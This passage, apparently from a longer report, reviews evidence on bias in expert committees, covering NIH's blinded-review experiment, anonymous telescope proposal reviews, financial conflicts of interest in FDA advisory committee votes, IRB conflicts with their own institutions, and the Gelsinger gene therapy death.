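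The best evidence of bias comes from *Arbiter of science* (2012), an analysis of 839 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. Companies with higher scientific status got faster approvals, and status in fields unrelated to the drug mattered more than status in the drug's own field. The opposite pattern would be more likely if reviewers used status only as evidence about the drug. The effect was also stronger after a major drug withdrawal elsewhere in the industry, when reviewers had most reason to fear a mistake. However, the analysis left out unapproved drugs, and Carpenter and colleagues found that leaving them out roughly halves the estimated advantage of large companies.

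Review times alone cannot show whether FDA held familiar companies to a lower standard, because a fast approval may be a correct decision made sooner. A better test would be whether those companies' drugs caused more harm after approval. The advantage is also not fixed, since the estimated effect of past submissions fell by half after a 1992 law under which companies pay fees to fund FDA's reviews.

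### What happened when NIH hid the applicants

If reviewers can't be trusted to weigh a proposer's record properly, a committee can hide it from them. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes NIH's test of this on 1,200 real grant applications that the agency had reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Black scientists had written 400 of them. Another 400 came from white scientists and were matched to the first group on original scores, field, career stage and other features. The last 400 were chosen at random from white scientists' applications. Staff removed names, institutions and other clues to identity from a copy of each application. Three new reviewers then scored the original and three others scored the redacted copy, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

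Redaction only partly hid applicants' identities. In 22% of reviews of redacted applications, the reviewer correctly named the scientist or research group. The rate was higher for the randomly chosen white scientists (27%) than for Black scientists (19%). Redaction did make reviewers' guesses about race less accurate. They correctly identified Black applicants as Black 58% of the time with the original applications and 28% of the time with the redacted ones.

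| Average score (lower is better) | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black scientists | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White scientists, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White scientists, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Hiding identities made white scientists' scores worse and left Black scientists' scores almost unchanged, which cut the gap between them by about half. The preregistered main test, of whether redaction affected the matched groups differently, was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). A second test, with the random group, was significant but not preregistered. Nakamura and colleagues argue that the similar pattern in both comparisons matters more than whether each was significant. Their argument is reasonable, but the result is still only suggestive.

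One explanation is that a halo effect from scientists' names and institutions had inflated the original scores. On this view, redaction removed an unfair advantage that mostly benefited white scientists, who are more often established. The other explanation is that applicants had written their proposals expecting reviewers to know who they were. A leader in some technique may have relied on their name instead of describing the method, so redaction left the application incomplete. If so, the effect of blinding would fade as applicants learned to write for reviewers who could not see their names.

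Separating the two explanations would require an experiment in which applicants know from the start that reviewers will not see their names. If well-known scientists filled in the missing details and still did worse with their names hidden, the halo explanation would be much more plausible. Even then, a reviewer who accepts a famous name in place of missing details may be relying on good evidence, if people with that record really do know the technique.

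One result concerns reputation more directly than race. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant's institution received little NIH money gave scores almost half a point worse, even after adjustment for the institution's actual funding and several other factors. But they guessed after scoring, so a reviewer who disliked an application may have inferred that its institution was poorly funded.

Taffe (2021), in *Blinding peer review*, notes that the experiment had no panel meetings, where members normally discuss the stronger applications and settle final scores. He also notes that the matched white applications, which had originally scored the same as the Black scientists' applications, scored better the second time. Nakamura and colleagues think this was regression to the mean: some of those applications had been unlucky in their first review and got more typical scores in the next. Most of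 Nakamura's team worked for the Center for Scientific Review, which runs NIH's peer review, so they had an interest in the result, although a contractor collected the data.

Redaction also takes a lot of staff time. Each application took two to eight hours to redact and another two to four to check. The centre reviewed 66,697 applications in 2024. Redacting and checking them all at the same pace would occupy roughly 130 to 400 people full time for a year.

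### Rating the team without giving it a score

NIH chose an easier change that leaves the names visible. Reviewers used to score each application from 1 to 9 on five criteria: significance, innovation, approach, investigators and environment (the institution and its resources). Reputation could therefore raise a famous scientist's scores for investigators and environment at a rich university, and the other three scores too if reviewers' good impression carried over to them (a halo effect).

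For most research grants with due dates from January 25, 2025, NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* groups the criteria into three factors. Reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. For the third factor, they judge whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient for the proposed work, and must explain any gap. A Nobel laureate and an unknown researcher should get the same judgement if both can do the work. The University of Kentucky's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* slides link the change to the redaction experiment and describe the problem as giving "big names a pass and unknowns extra scrutiny".

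The new rating limits how much reputation can officially count, but reviewers still consider expertise and resources when they choose the overall score. They also know who the applicant is while they score everything else, so the framework does little to stop them from overrating the rigor of a famous scientist's methods.

Jacobson (2026) reported the first outcome data in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*. He compared about 10,500 applications from the first round under the framework with a similar number from an earlier round. He used a regression to estimate how strongly each rating was associated with the overall score that reviewers gave before discussion. The weights below are standardised, so a weight of 0.5 means that a one standard deviation change in that rating is associated with a change of half a standard deviation in the overall score.

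| What reviewers rated | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Significance and innovation | 0.253 and 0.090 | 0.464 (one combined rating) |
| Approach | 0.654 | 0.558 |
| Investigators and environment | 0.048 and 0.009 | 0.021 (one combined rating) |

The importance rating clearly gained weight, partly because NIH now tells reviewers that it limits how good the overall score can be. The team's weight fell, but it was already tiny. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Reed, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 123,000 applications from 2010 to 2013, which also found that the investigators' score counted for far less than the approach score.

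These weights do not show that reputational bias has shrunk. If a famous name makes the methods look better, its influence is part of the weight for approach, and this regression cannot separate it. Replacing a nine-point scale with a yes-or-no judgement also leaves less variation, which tends to lower a standardised weight regardless of what reviewers think. To show a change in bias, NIH would have to compare scores for well-known and little-known applicants before and after the scale changed, and Jacobson's analysis does not make that comparison. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) offers interviews with panel chairs, but these contain impressions rather than data on outcomes.

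Later rounds will be harder to interpret. After a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, NIH had panels discuss only about a third of applications and let officials consider another third for funding without panel discussion. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (August 2026) proposed sorting applications into "Most Competitive" (the top 25%), "Competitive" and "Not Discussed". If officials then choose freely within such a broad top group, an applicant's reputation could influence their choice, whether or not it influenced the reviewers.

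### Judging the science before revealing the team

Staged disclosure is a compromise between hiding a record and showing it from the start. Reviewers judge the proposal without knowing whose it is and see the team's record only afterwards. Reviews of Hubble Space Telescope proposals have worked this way since 2018. According to Reid's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*, observers at the previous year's meetings found that almost half of the panel discussions turned to the people behind a proposal. Applicants now leave their identities out of their proposals, and panels rank the proposals on the science. People called "levelers" step in if the discussion drifts towards who the applicants might be.

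Panel members read a document about the team's expertise only after the ranking is final. They may flag a proposal for disqualification if the team clearly cannot carry it out, but they cannot recommend another in its place, so a strong record cannot raise a weak proposal's rank. In the first round, which had 489 proposals, panels raised no concerns about the expertise of any highly ranked team. This suggests that panels had picked out capable teams by judging the science alone, although they may also have been reluctant to reopen a finished ranking.

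Berkowitz (2021), in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, reports that about 30% of winning proposals in the first three rounds came from people who had never led a successful one, up from around 5% in the previous decade. The gap between men's and women's success rates shrank from about five percentage points to one. Johnson (2020), working with Jessica Kirk, found that women's proposals were significantly more likely to succeed in the five rounds after Hubble began removing information about the lead scientist than in the eleven before.

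Hubble had no comparison group, however, so other changes may have contributed. Junior astronomers told the institute that runs the telescope that anonymous review might encourage them to lead proposals. If it did, more newcomers could have won partly because more of them applied. The figures also don't show whether Hubble now does better science. When Berkowitz wrote, it was too early to know whether the new winners would publish as much as they had promised.

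ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, had less striking results. In 2019 it scrambled the list of team members so that reviewers could not tell who led a proposal, and in 2021 it hid the team entirely. *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (Carpenter, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) found that scientists who applied in every round dropped from the best rankings to average ones, while people applying for the second time moved up. (This Carpenter is an astronomer, not the political scientist who studied the FDA.) That is what one would expect if prominent names had been helping. But first-time applicants still ranked worst, and the share of winners who had never won before did not obviously change. That share was already about 30%, the level Hubble reached only after hiding names, so part of Hubble's jump may reflect how few new winners it had been choosing.

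Regional differences also mostly persisted. Proposals from East Asia still ranked below those from Europe and North America when reviewers did not know the teams, so the names were probably not the main cause. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, later examined more than 20,000 proposals over 13 rounds and found broadly similar ranking patterns before and after 2021. East Asian proposals improved in the later rounds, but ALMA had also replaced its panels with reviewers from the applicants' own teams, who worked separately, so nobody can separate the effect of anonymity from the effect of that change.

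### What blinding costs and where it fails

Blinding works best in a large field where many people could have written the same proposal. Grant applicants often work on narrow topics and cite themselves, as *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* points out, so an expert may recognise them from the data or the design alone. At the extreme, a review board inside an AI company always knows whose model it is judging, because there is only one possible proposer. Hubble applicants must anonymise their own proposals, which partly avoids the problem of recognition and spares staff the work of redaction. STScI's *HST Anonymous Proposal Reviews*, the current instructions to applicants, discourages any discussion of the team's experience, even in anonymous form.

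Early gains from blinding may not last or may have had another cause. The journal *Behavioral Ecology* accepted more papers by women after it began hiding authors' names. In *The cases for and against double-blind reviews*, Cox and Montgomerie (2019) used 4,865 papers from 2010 to 2018 to compare it with four journals that showed reviewers the names. *Behavioral Ecology* did not have a higher share of female authors than the most similar of the four. The researchers could not see how many women had submitted papers to each journal, so this is weak evidence about bias, but it does not suggest a lasting benefit.

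Hiding a record also removes any real information it contains. A French grant reviewer interviewed for *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* said that some teams write good proposals but lack the resources to carry them out, and that knowing a team helps reviewers spot this. Suppose a committee sees equal numbers of the two kinds of laboratory in the example above and cannot tell them apart. Its prior is then 6%, and a clean test result lowers the risk only to 1.4%. Under a 1% limit it would refuse both laboratories, although the true risk for the strong one is 0.45%.

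Staged disclosure can avoid that false rejection if the committee agrees on what the test result means before it sees the record, then adjusts for the record once. Hubble's version would not avoid it, because there a record can only count against a proposal. That does little harm when allocating telescope time, because there are always more good proposals than hours. A committee that reviews hazardous work has to decide whether a good safety record can ever be the deciding reason to approve a proposal and, if so, how many clean projects the proposer needs.

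## How members' financial interests affect their votes

Hiding the proposer's name doesn't remove committee members' own financial interests. Experts on FDA advisory committees have consulted for drug companies, owned their shares and given paid talks for them. A member with such ties might vote for a drug knowing it is poor, but psychologists worry more that the ties change how members read the evidence, so that they vote for a poor drug sincerely.

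### Biased but sincere

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether conflicts of interest bias judgment. In the first, 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms read five made-up cases in which a company proposed a way of presenting its accounts and the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them to audit it, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in it. Those working for the company accepted its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, an odds ratio of about 1.5.

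Nobody's pay depended on the answers, and the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

An auditor might still have given the answer an employer would want without believing it. The second experiment tested for this with 112 people in groups of four, each made up of the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about the company. Each agent first wrote a report for their client, which both sides saw, and then gave the experimenters a private valuation. The experimenters asked for an impartial figure and paid agents an extra $3 if theirs was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million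 on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents who knew their report was slanted could have corrected for it in the private valuation and collected the bonus, so they probably believed their figures.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Both groups were roughly $3 million to $4 million away from the experts' figure. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they had come within $1.5 million of that figure, but only 25% had. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have argued for one side find its arguments easier to recall, and that they may also change their beliefs to match what they have said in public.

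Agents' private valuations did not differ significantly whether they received a flat fee, a share of their client's gains, or the prospect of more business from the client. This is weak evidence that money does not matter, because there were only 56 agents and the sums were a few dollars. But the result does show that a role alone can bias people who gain nothing from the bias.

Doctors also seem to underestimate their own bias. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) describes a survey in which 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. In another study, 85% of doctors who accepted free trips to drug-company symposia said the trips would not influence their use of the drugs, but their prescriptions for those drugs nearly tripled. Committee members who sincerely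 say they are impartial may therefore be wrong.

The agents in these experiments had just argued a client's case, whereas many advisory committee experts with a tie to a drug company have only run a trial for it or bought its shares. Those who are paid to speak for a company or who sit on its advisory board are closer to the agents' situation.

### The first counts of FDA votes

In 2005 an FDA committee reviewed three COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Members who had consulted for the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting attracted attention because it was so striking, so it may not be typical.

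*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviewed all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted stricter rules. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug.

Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, repeated the analysis under contract to FDA. They added meetings up to early 2008 and included committees on medical devices and on biologics such as vaccines, for a total of 172 votes. The evidence on devices is thin because they had to leave out 69 of the 101 device meetings, those in which the main vote was on approval with conditions.

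Both teams compared members who had ties with members at the same meeting who had none, so everyone was judging the same product on the same evidence. They reported the relative risk, which is the chance that a member with a tie votes yes divided by the chance that a member without one does. A relative risk of 1.20 means members with ties were 20% more likely to vote yes. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

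| Members with ties to | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) |
| A rival company | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Either | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.21) |

Members with a financial stake in a product's sponsor were, if anything, less likely to support the product, although chance could explain that. Members with a stake in a rival were more likely to support it. This is nearly the opposite of what most people would expect. Ackerley and colleagues checked the second result with a simulation in which members with ties to a rival voted yes as often as members without ties. The simulation predicted about 83 yes votes from the members with rival ties, and chance alone could move that number between 72 and 93. Those members actually cast 95.

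FDA argued that the pattern cleared its advisers, because a vote for a competitor's product is a vote against one's own financial interest. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. They also pointed out that only 11 of their meetings could be used to study sponsor ties, and that FDA might screen those ties more strictly. FDA is right that voting for a competitor's product is not self-interested in the ordinary sense. But someone who earns consulting fees from several companies may care more about staying welcome in the industry than about one competitor's sales, and neither analysis could test for that.

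Both teams also checked whether excluding members with financial ties would have changed the results. It would have changed none in the first study and 7 of 139 in the second. Six of those seven changes would have created or broken a tied vote, and they went in both directions. Only one clear approval would have become a rejection, a 9–6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of the nasal flu vaccine FluMist outweighed its risks for certain young children.

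Removing members with sponsor ties made the margin less favourable to the product more often than it made it more favourable. This could suggest bias, but it is partly an artefact of unanimous votes. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and two members have ties, removing them shrinks the margin to 10–0 even though they voted like everyone else. When Ackerley and colleagues left out unanimous votes, removing members with ties made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

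Deleting conflicted members' votes afterwards does not remove the votes of colleagues they persuaded during the discussion. Both teams tested for this influence by checking whether committees with more conflicted members were more likely to favour the product. They found no significant relationship, but with only a few dozen contested votes, they could easily have missed a modest one.

### Members tied only to the sponsor

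The early studies counted a member who consulted for both the sponsor and a rival in both groups. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, separated these members from those whose only ties were to the sponsor. She also used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions between 1997 and 2011.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Approximate 95% confidence interval | Chance of such a vote, if it is 52% without ties |
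|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 62% |
| Sponsor and rivals | 1.16 | 0.77 to 1.75 | 56% |
| On the advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 84% |

The last column turns the odds ratios into probabilities. According to The New York Times, members as a whole had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor. If that is also the rate for members without ties, their odds are 52 to 48, or 1.08. Multiplying by 1.49 gives odds of 1.61, and 1.61 divided by 2.61 is 62%. A tie to the sponsor alone therefore goes with an increase of about ten percentage points. (The newspaper gives 63%, presumably from a slightly different starting rate.)

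Confidence intervals calculated from the published p-values call for some caution. The interval for advisory boards runs from a modest effect to near-automatic support. The interval for members with ties to both sides includes 1.49, so the data do not show that the second tie makes them more neutral. The 15,739 votes also contain less information than the same number of independent votes would, because the study had about three questions per meeting and one person's votes on the same drug are related.

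The Milbank Quarterly's press release *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that members who owned part of the sponsor, advised it or were paid to speak for it were more likely to vote in its favour if they had no ties to its competitors. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

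Advisers and speakers take the company's side as part of a job, so their results fit the experiments with agents. But companies also tend to invite people who already like their drugs, so the role may not explain all of the 4.97.

Even a real ten-point bias would rarely change a committee's decision. In a hypothetical panel of eleven, the ten members without financial ties each have a 52% chance of voting yes, independently of one another. They split 5–5 about 24% of the time, and the eleventh vote decides the outcome only when they do. If the eleventh member has a financial tie to the sponsor, the chance of a majority for the drug rises by about 24% of ten points, or 2.4 points. If that member sits on the sponsor's advisory board, it rises by about eight points. Real panels split evenly less often than this, because members hear the same evidence and tend to agree. In the first study, 34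 of the 76 votes were unanimous. Several members with the same tie would have a much larger effect, as they did with the painkillers.

### Why the studies disagree

Golec and Cooper studied much the same meetings as Pham-Kanter but found less evidence of bias. Their first report, the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), covered 5,719 votes on drugs and biologics from 1997 to 2012. Members with conflicts of interest voted for approval 64.9% of the time, compared with 62.3% for members without them. The difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the drug and the type of member.

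The mix of ties explains much of this disagreement. In the institute's data from 2002 onwards, 89% of conflicts involved a rival and 24.5% involved the sponsor. Some members had both, so only about 11% had a tie to the sponsor alone. If those members leaned ten points towards approval and nobody else with a tie leaned at all, the average gap between members with and without ties would be about one point, too small to detect with 663 votes by conflicted members. The report gives the same approval rate, 65%, for sponsor ties and rival ties, but more than half of its sponsor ties belonged to people who also had ties to rivals.

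Recusal also keeps the strongest conflicts out of the voting records. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a member with a conflict can vote only if FDA grants a waiver, for example when the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. The Searle Civil Justice Institute cites anecdotal evidence that FDA staff avoided proposing waivers for ties to the sponsor. The remaining ties were mostly small, with a median consulting fee of $5,000 and a median shareholding of $15,000.

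A member who holds $15,000 in shares could also gain only a small part of that sum from one vote. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that committee meetings had weak or insignificant effects on the companies' share prices. If a member's vote changed the result and the share price rose by 5%, the member would gain $750. Deliberate vote-selling is therefore an unlikely explanation, but unintentional bias is still possible, since it appeared in the experiments even when agents had nothing to gain.

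Expertise complicates the comparison further, because companies want to work with the same people FDA wants on its committees. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak positive relationship between conflicts and approval votes under FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader measure, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. The broader measure probably includes more of a field's leading experts, and if they are harder to convince, members with ties will vote against approval more often.

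An earlier version of that paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reports a change that supports this idea. When a 2007 law led FDA to exclude most members with conflicts, the average expertise of its committees dropped sharply and members voted for approval more often. If the excluded experts had been biased towards approval, we would expect approval votes to fall. But the same law pushed FDA to refer more new drugs to committees, and the number of votes roughly doubled for a few years. Some of the extra drugs may have been easy cases, which would raise the approval rate regardless of who was voting.

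Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, tried to measure advisers' skill and bias together. They gathered each adviser's publications, grants and degrees, as well as industry ties that advisers had declared in their papers or the government had recorded. Their statistical model estimates how well each member tells good drugs from bad ones and how much ties bias the member towards a yes vote. Advisers with ties were more skilled and more likely to vote for the drug, but removing the ties changed the chance of a yes vote only slightly. Cooper and Golec also found that ties and expertise go together, but they found a negative effect of ties on yes votes. The two teams defined broad ties differently, and the direction of the effect seems to depend on the definition.

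A committee might reasonably accept a small bias if members with financial ties have better judgement. Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes a follow-up in which Cooper and Golec compared recommendations with outside benchmarks, including FDA's own decisions. Committees with members who had conflicts of interest matched the benchmarks more often. Agreement with FDA's decisions is a poor test of accuracy, though, because FDA reads the committee's advice before deciding and may share its mistakes. Comparing the recommendations with each drug's later safety record would be more convincing.

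The researchers had interests of their own. A consumer group's researchers found a weak effect, a contractor for FDA found no evidence of one, and the institute behind the 2013 report had lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline on its board of overseers. These interests are a reason to look at the studies' numbers, which differ less than their summaries do. None of the studies shows that members with conflicts of interest regularly decide outcomes. The best evidence of bias concerns members whose only ties are to the sponsor, especially those on its advisory board, but nobody has shown how much of the difference in their votes those ties caused.

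### Public speakers and patient representatives

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies of meetings from 1997 to 2022. The evidence linking members' financial conflicts to their votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant link. The evidence was consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings, many of whom have a connection to the sponsor. Speakers with financial conflicts were more likely to testify in the product's favour, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. If half the speakers without conflicts were favourable, these ratios would mean that 75% to 86% of the speakers with conflicts were.

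Selection probably explains much of this. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting, and a company has little reason to fly in a critic. The money changed whose opinions the committee heard, even if it didn't change anyone's opinion. Speakers have no vote, so these odds ratios measure what speakers said, not how it affected the decision. That effect may depend on how moving the testimony was. The review also found that conflicts among members seem to have become less common after 2007, while conflicts among speakers did not.

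The FDA now has fewer advisers with direct ties to companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) found that the share of members reporting a conflict on two federal vaccine committees averaged about 6% and 2% from 2016 to 2024. Researchers have therefore begun to look at indirect ties, which are common among the patient and consumer representatives who sit alongside the scientists. These representatives rarely take money from drug companies themselves, but many help to run organisations that do.

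In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. They searched for every advocacy group in which a representative was active that year, then checked the group's annual reports and website for donations from drug companies. At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with such funding, and at 11%, the sponsor of the drug under review was one of the donors. On the nervous system committee, which reviewed aducanumab, a consumer representative had ties to an industry-funded group at 89% of meetings. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers assumed a group had no industry donors if they could not find a donor list.

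How common financial ties are doesn't show whether they affect votes. A representative may help run a patient group that receives donations from a drug company and still judge that company's drug fairly, and Kanter and Mankowitz leave the effect on votes as a separate question. The 2013 report has a little evidence on direct ties. Patient representatives with conflicts of interest voted for approval 86% of the time, compared with 68% for those without. For consumer representatives, the figures were 69% and 56%. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the 86% figure is probably based on little more than a dozen votes.

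Consumer representatives usually hold only one or two votes on a committee, but those can decide a close result, and at least 60% of votes are not unanimous. Their voting records could also provide better evidence of whether funding influences votes than most of the existing data. Only 39 representatives covered 224 meetings, so many voted on drugs from many different companies. Researchers could compare how the same person voted when the sponsor was funding his or her organisation and when it was not. This would remove fixed differences between people, such as a general enthusiasm for new drugs, which earlier studies could not separate from the effect of funding.

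## Committees that review their own colleagues and employers

A committee member can have a stake in a decision without taking any money from the proposer. Most IRBs belong to universities and review studies by those universities' own researchers. An approved study can bring the university grants, fees from drug companies and prestige. Unlike FDA advisers who consult for a drug's sponsor, board members gain little directly, but their employer benefits, and so do colleagues they may see every week.

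Recusal can't solve the problem of a committee reviewing its own employer's studies. A US IRB needs at least five members, but only one has to come from outside the institution, and that member doesn't have to be present for a vote to count. If everyone whose employer stood to gain from a study recused themselves, only one person might remain to decide on it. Federal rules bar members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflict of their own, but according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), no federal rule requires an IRB to manage conflicts that come from its parent organisation's business.

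### Reviewing friends, rivals and bosses

For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of IRBs at 34 American research institutions. The title comes from a co-chair who said "We are all part of the same club." She compared one investigator's visit to a locker room, with the men on the board chumming around, and wondered how much these friendships affected the board's ability to protect study participants. Another interviewee said that drug companies send more trials to institutions whose boards work quickly. Klitzman calls such interests "indirect financial" conflicts, because the money goes to a colleague or the institution rather than the member.

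A reviewer's rank can matter as much as friendship. One board included a resident, a doctor still in training, who told senior doctors in his own department what was wrong with their study plans. The board told him he could recuse himself, since the department might not like a resident "rattling cages", but he felt comfortable continuing. A resident more worried about getting a reference might have stepped aside or kept quiet.

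These ties can also lead to false rejections. Members sometimes review the work of direct competitors, and an institution may want to stop research that could embarrass it. At one university, researchers planned to use employees' health records to find out whether low-paid staff had the same access to care as better-paid staff. The president and administration refused, citing confidentiality. The interviewee who described this thought the university was protecting itself, because the study might have found that access was unequal. Klitzman doubts that favours to friends and obstruction of rivals cancel out, because a board may lean one way at any given time.

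However, removing everyone with a connection can also remove expertise the board needs. One board could not use a cardiologist because he consulted for all the companies, and nobody else on the board knew the field. Another board let a member explain his research group's plan, which looked "a little crazy" on paper, to give healthy volunteers a particular drug. The explanation helped, and the board was still tough on the group's protocols.

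Klitzman did not watch any meetings or read any minutes. His interviews show how collegial ties might affect a decision, but not how often they do.

### What IRB members say in surveys

In 2005, Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues sent a survey to 893 institutional review board (IRB) members at 100 academic institutions. More than a third of respondents had a financial tie to industry, such as research funding or consulting fees. Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014 and compared the results in *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (2015). The comparison covers 439 members from the first survey and 493 from the second, according to the journal's press release, *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015).

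| | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **All members** | | |
| Had a tie to industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a protocol they thought was not ready | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Thought another member's industry tie had biased the presentation of a protocol | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| **Members with a conflict of interest** | | |
| Always disclosed it | 54.9% | 80.0% |
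| Voted on a protocol despite it | 35.2% | 24.9% |

The question about pressure comes closest to measuring the institution's stake. The share of members reporting pressure to approve something they thought was not ready fell by almost half, but was still one in ten. The survey did not establish whether those members gave their approval. It may also miss the people most influenced by their employer, because someone who already sees a study the way the university does will not feel pressured.

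The quarter in the last row of the table is a quarter of members with conflicts, not of all members. Voting with a conflict breaks federal rules. The fall from 35% was not statistically significant, and these groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% who always disclosed is 65% to 89%, which suggests that only a few dozen people answered.

Members noticed bias both for and against companies. In 2014, 8% reported a pro-industry bias in how colleagues presented protocols and 14% reported an anti-industry bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015). A member might criticise a protocol unfairly because of a tie to a rival company or a general distrust of industry. But these are members' opinions of one another, and someone who likes companies may see an anti-industry bias where a colleague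 sees ordinary caution.

Chairs seem to know less about conflicts than they think. Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts* describes a companion survey from 2005 of 107 chairs about their boards' policies. A third of the boards did not require voting members to disclose ties to industry. All 47 chairs who had dealt with a member's conflict in the past year said that members never voted on protocols in which they had a conflict. But in the survey of members at the same group of institutions, only 64.5% of those with conflicts said they never voted on such protocols, and 19.4% said they always did. Both surveys were anonymous, so nobody can match chairs with their own boards' members, but the gap is too wide for the chairs to have been right in general.

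### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, died in September 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). He had a mild form of a disorder in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood, and he controlled it with medication. The researchers injected him with an engineered virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed, and he died four days later of multiple organ failure.

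The trial's sponsor was James Wilson, a Penn professor whom Steinbrook describes as widely considered one of the world's leading gene transfer researchers. Wilson ran Penn's gene therapy institute, chaired a department, and had founded a company, Genovo, that stood to gain if the research succeeded. *The Wall Street Journal* later valued his shares at $13.5 million, although Wilson maintains that he made far less. Penn had approved his arrangement with Genovo and also owned shares in the company. The university's IRB was therefore reviewing a trial sponsored by a prominent member of its own faculty, in which both he and the university had a financial interest.

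The US government alleged that problems with earlier participants should have led the researchers to stop the trial before Gelsinger joined it, and that NIH and the FDA had received false statements about the study. In 2005, Penn paid $517,496 to settle and a participating children's hospital in Washington paid $514,622, according to *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2005). Three investigators accepted limits on their clinical research. *Settlement reached in Gelsinger death* reports that Penn also had to increase its IRB's oversight of clinical research.

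Penn and the investigators admitted nothing and said they had acted lawfully throughout, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*. The family's lawsuit also ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on what happened. In *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania*, the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson points out that nobody examined the FDA's original charges in detail, and that the settlement's terms may reflect the power of federal fraud investigations as much as the merits of the case.

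The record doesn't show that money swayed the IRB, although the case is often told as a story about money. The FDA and an NIH committee, neither of which had shares in Genovo, had also reviewed the trial. If the government's allegations were true, the most serious failures came after approval, when the researchers did not stop the trial or report accurately. Even a completely independent board would have had trouble catching this from the same reports. Ambition and overconfidence may have mattered too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (2009) reports that James Wilson now says researchers should have done the basic laboratory and animal studies first. Skipping ahead to human trials was a common mistake in a field that had promised a great deal.

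### A fake device and three commercial boards

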